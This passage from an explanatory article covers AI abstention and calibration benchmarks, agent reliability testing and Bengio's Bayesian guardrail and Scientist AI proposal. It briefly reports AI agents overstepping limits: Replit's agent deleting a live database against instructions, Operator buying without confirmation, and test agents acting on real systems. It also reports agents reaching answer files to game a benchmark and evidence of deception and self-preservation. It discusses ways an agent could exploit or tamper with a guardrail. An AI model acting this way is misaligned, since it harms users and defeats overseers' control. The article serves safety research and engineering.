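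GPT-4o's abstentions also removed more right answers than wrong ones. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could decline, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, which is about 34 fewer right answers and 23 fewer errors per 100 questions. That is an improvement only if an error loses more than about 1.5 times the points that a right answer earns. The instructions may have made it too cautious, because they warned that some questions might have no correct option, when all of them had one. GPT-4o's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so a separate program that applied a cut-off to them could probably have chosen better which questions to decline.

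In the last part of the study, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Higher thresholds led to more abstentions, but the models didn't follow them exactly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time even at a threshold of 46%. Gemma hardly abstained at thresholds below 80% until the researchers rephrased the instruction. They tried 20 versions and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. These models are no longer the most capable, but the result shows that stating a threshold doesn't guarantee a model will apply it.

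### Answering more or erring less

Suppose a model has well-calibrated confidence in its answers to 100 questions: 95% for 30 questions, 80% for 20, 60% for 20 and 30% for the other 30. The table shows the average result when the model answers only the questions where its confidence is above a chosen level.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
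|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% only | 28.5 | 1.5 | 28.5 | 27 | 24 |
| 80% and above | 44.5 | 5.5 | 44.5 | 39 | **28** |
| 60% and above | 56.5 | 13.5 | 56.5 | **43** | 16 |
| All | 65.5 | 34.5 | **65.5** | 31 | −38 |

Lowering the confidence threshold for answering adds both right answers and errors, and the penalty for errors determines how low the threshold should go. Changing the threshold only trades right answers against errors. To give more right answers without more errors, the model has to be more accurate, or its confidence has to separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply.

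### Radiology cases and the cost of a confident mistake

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built this trade-off into RadLE 2.0, a benchmark of 200 radiology cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each of 16 models had to give a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4, or reply "I don't know". A high-confidence diagnosis earned full points if it was correct and lost the same number if it was wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero.

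Radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 possible points. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Of the models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro made the most correct diagnoses, nearly as many as the radiologists, but it scored lower than Claude because the scoring deducts points for confident mistakes.

In an invented example with 200 cases, a fully confident diagnosis gains 10 points if right and loses 10 if wrong, while declining scores 0. A model that is always fully confident, with 110 cases right and 90 wrong, scores 1,100 − 900 = 200. Another that gets 95 right and 25 wrong with full confidence, and declines 80, scores 950 − 250 = 700, despite making fewer correct diagnoses.

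The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models trained specifically for medicine gave a diagnosis in nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first on a separate measure of how well models identify cases to hand to a radiologist.

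If a correct answer gains as many points as a wrong answer loses, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold may be too low when a wrong diagnosis could lead to unnecessary surgery. If answers given with lower stated confidence also gain and lose equal amounts, a model that is 51% sure gets its best average score by claiming full confidence. The score would then reward the model for knowing when to abstain, but not for stating its confidence accurately.

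Models' accuracy on radiology cases has improved quickly. On the 50 cases of the first RadLE in 2025, radiologists got 83% right and the best model about 30%. Within three months, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported an average of 57% for Google's new model.

### A general test that penalises wrong answers

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026. It consists of factual questions about business, law, health, software and other fields. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstentions count as zero and the implied threshold is again 50%. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

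Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 would rank first if wrong answers carried no penalty, but Gemini 4 Carbon would overtake it once the penalty exceeded about half a point. With a penalty of 3, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2.

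Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but it got fewer than half of the questions right, since it isn't in the top three. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the benchmark's earlier version in September, at 1%. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost all of them.

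The companies' rankings have changed within a year. When the benchmark first appeared, Anthropic's models led because they hallucinated less, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated at over three times the rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In the newest results, Google's models make the fewest errors and Anthropic's are the most accurate. The two versions use different questions, so their scores aren't comparable, but the reversal suggests that developers can change how readily their models guess.

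### Whether confidence holds up on unfamiliar questions

Using a threshold assumes that answers given at 80% confidence will be right as often on new questions as on those used to check the model. In the invented model above, the 20 questions at 80% gain 4 points in total when the penalty is 3. If only 65% of such answers are right in an unfamiliar field, 20 questions there lose 8 points, even though the model still states 80% confidence.

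There is little evidence on how these models perform when the subject changes. Kumaran and colleagues corrected GPT-4o's probabilities on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and tested them on another 1,000 from the same collection, so their results provide little information about other subjects. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on its public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. This small gap makes it unlikely that the models had simply memorised the public questions, but both sets cover the same fields.

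Other results give reason for caution. Image classifiers generally become less well calibrated as image quality drops, and in RadLE 2.0 many models remained confident on cases they got wrong. Kalai and colleagues mention the question of which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. It looks like a familiar riddle but is rare in ordinary text, and some models may get it wrong.

Before relying on a confidence threshold in a new field, a developer can collect questions from that field with known answers and measure the model's accuracy at each confidence level. If the model's confidence still tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, recalibration can make the threshold reliable again. If its confidence is the same for both, recalibration won't help, and repeated sampling may not either, because the samples can all contain the same error. The developer then needs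 a check from outside the model, such as a trusted database or an expert.

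## Testing AI agents by repeating and varying their tasks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, such as running code or issuing a refund. It can therefore do harm directly, whereas a language model that just answers questions does harm only when somebody acts on a wrong answer. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and Replit's chief executive apologised.

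Developers usually compare agents by the share of tasks they complete in a single run. That share counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each, and it doesn't show whether the agent would complete the same task tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore repeated the tasks and varied the conditions. They measured four properties that engineers look for in aircraft, nuclear reactors and other dangerous systems:

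- consistency, or whether the agent behaves the same way each time
- robustness, or whether it still succeeds when conditions change
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, which they use narrowly to mean how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does

### Fifteen models and two sets of tasks

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, calculations or reading files, and each has one short correct answer. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

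Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores, averaged over the two benchmarks. All except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Same outcome in repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
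| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rephrased instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues found that it rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. But the two scales are hard to compare, because even the least reliable agent scored 0.69, so reliability had much less room to rise than accuracy did. The most reliable agent scored 0.18 higher, which is more than half the distance from 0.69 to a perfect score.

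### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, while another always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | 90% chance on every task | Certain success on 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks completed at least once in five runs | 99.999% | 90% |
| Tasks completed five times in a row | 59% | 90% |
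| Consistency score | 0.64 | 1 |

The 59% is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times. If $p$ is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, the paper's consistency score for that task is $(2p-1)^2$, and the overall score is the average over all tasks. For the first agent, $p$ is 0.9 on every task, which gives $(1.8-1)^2 = 0.64$. For the second, $p$ is either 1 or 0, and both give a score of 1. A company could identify the tasks the second agent fails and give them to a person, but the first agent might fail on any task.

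The study ran each task five times, which makes agents look slightly more consistent than they are. Over so few runs, chance moves the observed success rate away from the true one, so the first agent would score about 0.71 on average. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

An earlier version of the formula gave a task a score of zero unless all five runs agreed. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported consistency scores of 30% to 75% using that version. Four readers pointed out the mistake, and the researchers corrected it before final publication. Princeton University's *Methodology* still shows the old formula, so anyone using a published score should check which version produced it.

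Consistency also doesn't measure skill, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. On *Benchmark*, Princeton University's page of GAIA results, an agent with 12.9% accuracy has a consistency score of 0.84, the same as three agents with accuracies of 68.5%, 73.3% and 79.2%.

### Different routes to the same result

An agent can reach the right answer by a different route each time, which makes its work harder to audit. Rabanser and colleagues used two scores to measure how similar the routes are. The first compares the mix of actions in each run, and the second compares their order, based on how many changes would turn one sequence into the other. If an agent searches, opens a page and calculates in one run, and opens a page, searches and calculates in the next, the first score is 1 and the second is 0.33.

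All 15 agents scored higher on the mix than on the order. The researchers think this shows a weakness in planning, but some of the gap arises because a change of order lowers only the order score. Taking different routes may also help an agent get around an unexpected obstacle.

Resource use also varied, especially on GAIA. The resource scores there correspond to an average standard deviation of about 26% to 62% of the mean for measures such as time, money and number of actions. A company that budgets for the average run could therefore face much larger bills for some runs.

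The variation is surprising because the researchers had turned off the random choice of words wherever a model allowed it. Small rounding differences remained, and these can depend on how busy a company's servers are. Reasoning models don't offer this setting and ran with their defaults, so comparing their consistency with that of other models isn't entirely fair. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

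### Faulty tools and rephrased requests

Taguchi deliberately varied noise factors to find a clay that tolerated them. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately varied the conditions in which agents worked, and scored each agent by dividing its accuracy under the altered conditions by its normal accuracy. A score of 0.9 means the agent kept 90% of its normal accuracy, and scores can't exceed 1.

The first test introduced faults, such as timeouts, server errors and refused connections, into each tool call with a probability of 0.2. The second test changed data formats and the names of database fields. For example, a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". For the third test, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typing errors and incomplete sentences. One example in the paper is "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel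 tower?"

Agents coped better with faults than with rephrased instructions. Averaged over the two benchmarks, 12 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for faults, but only 2 did for rephrasing. In Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.2 normally completed 60.3% of the tasks and did just as well with faults. Its rephrasing score of 0.872 implies that it completed only about 52.6% when the instructions were rephrased. That drop is equivalent to two of the 26 tasks, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the same pattern appears across the models.

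Rephrasing tasks hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent in τ-bench has few valid actions to choose from, which limits the errors a misreading can cause. On GAIA, an agent that misreads a question may start the wrong search and base every later step on what it finds.

However, the fault test seems to have been mild. In the paper's code outline, the testing program itself retries a failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The chance that all three retries fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. With 20% of calls failing at first, the agent would see a fault in only 0.2 × 0.105, or about 2%, of its calls. In a task with ten calls, it would have about an 81% chance of seeing no faults. If the experiments followed this outline, the high scores show that agents tolerate occasional faults, but not that they could work through a serious outage.

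Some of the lost accuracy could come from the paraphrasing itself, because GPT-4o may have changed the meaning of some instructions. The paper mentions removing very short paraphrases but describes no check of their meaning. In one printed example, "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me---three total", which no longer specifies that the bags are checked, though the main results don't use that example's style.

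### How well agents judged their own work

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. The agent could see the full record of what it had done. They asked for a rating because AI companies rarely give customers access to a model's internal probabilities.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. On GAIA, only Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently too cautious. On τ-bench, every agent was overconfident, though the newer Claude models were somewhat less so.

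Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures improved less consistently. The study measures this ability by the AUROC of the agent's stated confidence, for which 0.5 is no better than chance. This score generally rose on τ-bench, but it did not improve noticeably on GAIA and fell for some of the newest models. The most accurate agent on GAIA scored 0.57, while the least accurate scored 0.73. An agent can therefore estimate its overall success rate well and still give its user little help in deciding which results to check.

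The overall predictability score can hide this weakness. It is one minus the Brier score, so an agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. The most accurate agent on GAIA succeeded on 79.2% of its attempts and had a predictability score of 0.80. If it had stated 79% confidence every time, it would have scored about 0.84 without distinguishing between tasks. Part of the rise in overall reliability may therefore come from higher accuracy rather than better self-assessment.

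### Why safety is not part of the average

To measure safety, GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for broken rules. On τ-bench these included changing a booking without permission, refunding the wrong amount and skipping an identity check. Each run with a violation received a weight for its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{weight} \mid \text{violation}].$$

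GPT-5.2 broke a rule in 5.1% of cases on τ-bench. These violations had an average weight of 0.625, so its score was 1 − 0.051 × 0.625 = 0.968.

Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of overall reliability because an average would hide rare disasters. Suppose safety counted for a quarter of the total, and an agent behaved perfectly except for a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks. Its safety score would be 0.99, and its overall score would fall by only 0.0025, which a slight improvement in consistency could offset. The researchers therefore report safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint that allows no deterioration.

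The separate score is still an average, so an agent that makes a minor mistake in 4% of its tasks also scores 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25). Anyone choosing between the two agents needs to see how often violations occur and how severe they are. The highest weight is also only four times the lowest, although losing a database can easily cost thousands of times as much as a small billing error.

Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, and the paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity. In Princeton University's tracker, though, 10 of the 15 agents have an average severity weight of at least 0.5, the value for medium severity.

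According to the paper, systematic testing could have revealed the weakness in Replit's agent before release. It suggests checking how severe the agent's errors are and whether it still obeys the ban on deleting the database when the task is worded differently. The researchers didn't test Replit's agent, but this approach would probably work if the agent often ignored the ban. If an agent deletes a database only once in 1,000 runs, the 130 ordinary runs on τ-bench have only about a 12% chance of including a deletion. Even if none of the 130 runs included one, the true rate could be as high as about 2%.

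### Limiting the damage an agent can do

Tests can easily miss a rare failure, so an organisation also needs to limit the damage such a failure could do. This limit, like a bank's cap on exposure, works even if nobody knows how likely the failure is.

The most direct way to limit an agent is to narrow its permissions. Replit's agent was instructed not to delete the database, but it was still technically able to. If an agent's account can read the live database but not change it, the agent can't damage it, however the model interprets its instructions. A small program around the agent can enforce other rules, such as never deleting files outside one folder. Rabanser and colleagues suggest researching such programs, because developers can check a small program much more thoroughly than a language model.

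A limit on each action may not be enough. If an agent can issue refunds of up to $500 without a supervisor's approval, 100 mistaken refunds of $400 would cost $40,000, so the company also needs a daily limit on total refunds. Agents need limits during tests too. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had acted on real outside systems.

Organisations can also make an agent's actions reversible. If they save a copy of a database before every change, they lose only the time it takes to restore the data after a mistaken deletion. This works only if the agent can't delete the copies too. An organisation can't take back a password leaked by email, but it can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes so that someone can cancel them.

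Retries need particular care. If an agent issues a refund but loses its connection before receiving confirmation, trying again may refund the customer twice. The payment system can prevent this by numbering each refund and ignoring a second request with the same number. The study's fault test doesn't seem to cover this case, because in the printed outline a call that ends in a fault never reaches the tool.

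The system can ask a person to confirm costly steps that can't be reversed. Suppose a check costs $1 of someone's time and catches half of all mistakes. If a mistake would cost $2,000, the check is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 0.1%. If a mistake would cost $20, the chance has to be above 10%. People who have to approve hundreds of harmless steps a day may also stop reading the requests.

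A user's confirmation of a purchase has to be enforced outside the agent's control. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites for people, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A payment system that blocks the purchase until the user approves it would have prevented this.

All these limits make an agent less useful. An agent that can't change the database can't repair it, and one that needs approval at night may have to wait until morning. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on how independently it works. A coding assistant that succeeds on 90% of its tasks may be useful if a programmer reviews its work, but the same success rate may be unacceptable for an agent that works alone.

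### Whether more capable agents will be reliable anyway

Rabanser and colleagues argue that even if better models make fewer mistakes, reliability needs a separate measure until agents are nearly perfect, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that a perfect agent would also be consistent and could truthfully claim 100% confidence, but they note that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep creating harder tasks.

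Their *New Paper* post suggests that when agents work independently and mistakes are serious, reliability would stop being a separate problem only once accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent that does 1,000 tasks a day would fail ten times a day at 99% accuracy, but only once every 100 days at 99.999%. The researchers doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach this level, though they call their findings tentative.

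The objection is partly right even below those levels. If $a$ is the average success rate, the consistency score can't be lower than $(2a-1)^2$. That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so high accuracy forces the score up. The four most accurate agents in the tracker also have the four highest overall reliability scores. But the most reliable agent has only the fourth-highest accuracy, and the most accurate one has one of the two lowest scores for telling successes from failures. Capability seems to improve some parts of reliability much more than others.

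Rabanser and colleagues expect the reliability of AI agents to improve more slowly than a straight line through their early results, which would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They think that going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. There is little evidence yet for either forecast.

### Test errors and newer models

The tests contained mistakes that could have distorted the results. The researchers checked their GAIA software and found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers. Agents had also often gone straight to websites that published the answers. The researchers closed these loopholes for the final version. They also fixed a fault that had made agents fail every task with a certain type of spreadsheet, regardless of the models' abilities.

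Errors in the answer key can also make an agent look unreliable. On the full set of 50 airline tasks, an agent could lose points for a confident, correct answer because the key was wrong. Predictability improved for almost all agents when the researchers used only the 26 verified tasks.

The researchers used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do. For each benchmark, they used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Another scaffold might retry failed calls differently or check the agent's work before submitting it. The results therefore apply to combinations of models and scaffolds, and a company that builds its own agent could get quite different scores with the same model.

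The final version added newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In late November 2026 the tracker had no results for models released after May, so it can't show whether the pattern holds for the latest ones.

An organisation can run its own tests without waiting for those results. Rabanser and colleagues advise organisations to build tests from their own tasks and data, and to repeat them as models and conditions change. An airline could, for example, test a new agent on a copy of its booking database by making the same refund request several times in different words and checking that the agent refunds the correct amount every time.

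## A proposal to block actions that a plausible hypothesis calls harmful

Repeated testing is a poor way to learn about failures that must never happen, such as fatal accidents caused by an AI agent, because measuring how often they happen means letting some happen. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action just before the agent takes it. A separate program, the guardrail, keeps many hypotheses about how the world works and weights them by the evidence. It blocks an action if a hypothesis with enough weight predicts serious harm.

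The researchers compare the hypotheses to a committee in which every member has a theory that fits the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead acts on its most pessimistic member's estimate, it can't underestimate the danger, though it may forbid many actions.

### Three hypotheses about one software update

In an invented example, an agent at a water company wants to update the software of a town's pumps. Serious harm here means the town loses water for a day.

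| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the pumps are the tested model | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Some pumps are an older model | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| The update stops any pump that is running | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0300 |

The last column adds up to 0.033, the average chance of harm. About nine tenths of it comes from the hypothesis with the least weight. The average does not show this epistemic uncertainty, because it would also be 0.033 if the chance of harm were 0.033 under all three hypotheses.

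The cautious rule drops hypotheses with too little weight and uses the highest chance of harm among the rest. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all heavier ones. The second hypothesis's share of that combined weight is 0.25/0.95, or 0.26, and the third's is 0.05.

| Rule | Estimated chance of harm | If the limit is 5% | If the limit is 2% |
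|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.3% | allow | block |
| Cautious, α = 0.3 | 0.1% | allow | allow |
| Cautious, α = 0.1 | 1% | allow | allow |
| Cautious, α = 0.04 | 60% | block | block |

When $\alpha$ falls below 0.05, the estimate jumps from 1% to 60%. With a limit of 2%, the supposedly cautious rule at $\alpha = 0.1$ allows an update that the plain average would block, because the rule has dropped the only hypothesis that predicts a disaster.

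### How evidence changes the weights

Each hypothesis $\tau$ starts with a prior weight $P(\tau)$. Every observation $z$ multiplies the weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, and the program then rescales all the weights to add up to 1:

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\prod_{z \in D} P_\tau(z).$$

The result is the posterior. Suppose a pump stutters during a test, which had a probability of 0.8 under the third hypothesis and 0.2 under the other two. The probability of the third hypothesis then rises from 5% to about 17%.

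The first guarantee assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, that the hypotheses are distinct and can be listed, and that the true one is on the list with a prior weight above zero. The weight of the truth then approaches 1, so after some number of observations it exceeds every other weight. From then on, a simple rule gives an upper limit on the true risk. The program picks the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and chance of harm. If that hypothesis has weight $\tilde w$ and chance of harm $\tilde h$, and the truth has $w^*$ and $h^*$, then

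$$w^*\tilde h \;\ge\; \tilde w\tilde h \;\ge\; w^*h^*.$$

The first step holds because the true hypothesis has the largest weight, and the second holds because the program picked the largest product. Dividing by $w^*$ gives $\tilde h \ge h^*$.

For the pumps, this rule picks the third hypothesis and its estimate of 60%. If the third hypothesis had a weight of only 0.003, its product would be 0.0018. The rule would then pick the second hypothesis and its estimate of 1%, even if the third were true. More data would eventually correct the mistake, but the water company can't use the theorem to determine when it has enough.

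### A weaker guarantee for an agent that acts

An agent's choices affect what it observes next, so its data are not independent. The posterior weight of the true hypothesis may therefore never approach 1, but Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight.

They explain this with a share price. If a price doesn't rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise a buyer could expect a profit. One divided by the weight on the true hypothesis behaves like such a price, so the chance that this weight ever falls below a twentieth of its starting value is also at most 1 in 20.

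So if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta P(\tau^*)$, where $\tau^*$ is the truth, the cautious rule keeps the truth at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$. As long as it does,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau_i),$$

where $I^\alpha$ is the set of hypotheses it keeps. This is maximin applied only to hypotheses that remain plausible.

If the three pump hypotheses began with equal weights, a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The third hypothesis then counts as plausible, and the company can't install the update. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, $\alpha$ has to be below about 0.00005, so a hypothesis with a weight of 1 in 20,000 can block an action. A longer list is more likely to include the truth, but it also allows more far-fetched hypotheses to block actions.

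The paper also gives a bound that doesn't require finding the set $I^\alpha$. This bound is the largest product of weight and harm, divided by $\delta P(\tau^*)$. For the pumps it is 0.03/0.017, or about 180%, which rules nothing out.

This second guarantee allows conditions to change, because each hypothesis describes a whole sequence of observations. But the true hypothesis must also describe the change, and must have had some prior weight before it happened.

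### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten random yes-or-no features visible to the agent, and a hidden list determined which features paid. There were 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. Each reward varied around its arm's average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeded a limit, set at roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, the machine exploded and the episode ended. Pursuing high rewards therefore risked an explosion, much as pursuing profit can conflict with safety.

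An episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward.

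Even a guardrail that used the true risk allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or 93%. To keep that chance below 5%, the limit would have to be about 0.2% per action.

The researchers also checked the estimates in 10,000 episodes with random actions, no blocking and no explosions. For larger values of $\alpha$, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theory required, but this was due to the less dangerous actions. When an action's true risk was 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low.

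The experiment's conditions were ideal, since the truth was always among the 1,024 hypotheses. The results demonstrate the trade-off between safety and reward, but they are not evidence that the cautious rule beats averaging.

### Scientist AI and LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor whose research helped found modern deep learning, wants to build a much larger system for this kind of checking. He and his colleagues call it the Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. People could use it for scientific research, as a guardrail for AI agents, and to help build more capable AI safely.

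In June 2025 Bengio started a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the proposal. LawZero (2025) said it was responding to evidence of deception and self-preservation in leading AI models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero had begun with $40 million from philanthropists and that the system was still under construction. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January 2026 that his optimism about a technical solution had risen "by a big margin". In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing core components. Canada and Germany committed C$300 million in September, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

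LawZero's main publication so far on why such a system would be safe is the formal argument by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. At its centre is a Predictor, a network that estimates how probable a statement is, given the data. The argument relies on three features of the design:

- The training data record most texts as claims. "The supplier wrote that the pumps are safe" is a different statement from "the pumps are safe", so the Predictor can learn that suppliers exaggerate without copying them.
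- Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, so it has no direct reason to learn to steer events.
- A guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm from an answer or action with the odds if the system abstains. If the ratio is too high, the system withholds the answer and can switch to a fallback.

The increase in risk that a limit on the odds ratio allows depends heavily on the chance of harm if the system does nothing. With a maximum ratio of ten, the system could raise that chance from 0.1% to about 1%, or from 30% to about 81%.

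According to the theorem, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous behind this guardrail, under the paper's assumptions. A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose a disaster required 20 such mistakes, each with an independent 10% chance. The probability of all 20 occurring together would be $10^{-20}$. If one flaw in training caused all of them, the probability could be as high as 10%. The researchers argue that their training method does not directly encourage such a pattern, so only an accidental correlation could produce it. Whether that holds for a real network has to be tested.

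The argument covers only hidden goals inside the Predictor, not human misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The researchers give requirements for recording texts as claims but no finished algorithm. LawZero calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The guardrail seems less cautious than the 2024 rule because it uses the Predictor's single estimate of the posterior probability, which for the pumps would be 3.3% rather than 60%.

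### Objections and replies

**Calculating the posterior exactly takes too much computing power.** Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 hypotheses, but 300 features give more hypotheses than there are atoms in the observable universe. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the weights, and using similar methods to search for a cautious hypothesis. This makes the calculation feasible but adds errors that the theorems don't cover. An agent might also learn which harmful actions the network wrongly allows, and the researchers list this as an open problem.

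The 2024 method needs data that contain information about harm, but it doesn't need a written definition. The researchers leave collecting such data to future work. If a rule is ambiguous, each reading can be a separate hypothesis, so a plausible reading that forbids an action can block that action.

The same approach may help against tampering. The hypotheses "the town has lost its water" and "the sensor reports that the town has lost its water" fit the data equally well while the sensor works. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail will probably keep both. If the first hypothesis also treats disabling the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with it. After a successful attempt, the sensor's false reports would count as evidence for the wrong hypothesis.

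**The true hypothesis may not be among those considered.** Suppose a coin is fair, but the program considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Whenever heads are ten ahead, which is common after 100 tosses, the first hypothesis has a weight of 98%, and whenever tails are ten ahead, the second does. The weights keep swinging forever, and the program is often almost certain of something false.

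Bengio and colleagues reply that, for independent data, the weight concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. This helps only partly, because a hypothesis can predict ordinary events well and still be wrong about the rare event that causes harm. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that any proof of safety depends on a model of the world. LawZero's theorem has the same limit, since it defines safety relative to what the available data could reveal.

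**Too much caution makes the system useless.** The hypothesis that the thousandth update will stop every pump fits 999 safe updates perfectly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such hypotheses can remain plausible however much data is collected, and they don't bound how much useful work the guardrail would block. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a related result for language models. If no algorithm can decide whether an output breaks a policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. This result rules out perfect guardrails for such policies, but it doesn't refute a claim about probabilities or show how often errors occur.

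**A guard has to be as capable as the agent it checks.** *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone with such a guard would still use the untrusted agent. One answer is that a system that only predicts can't take actions such as installing an update. LawZero's design leaves acting to separate code that people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls, such as the permission limits that protect a database from a coding agent.

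### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

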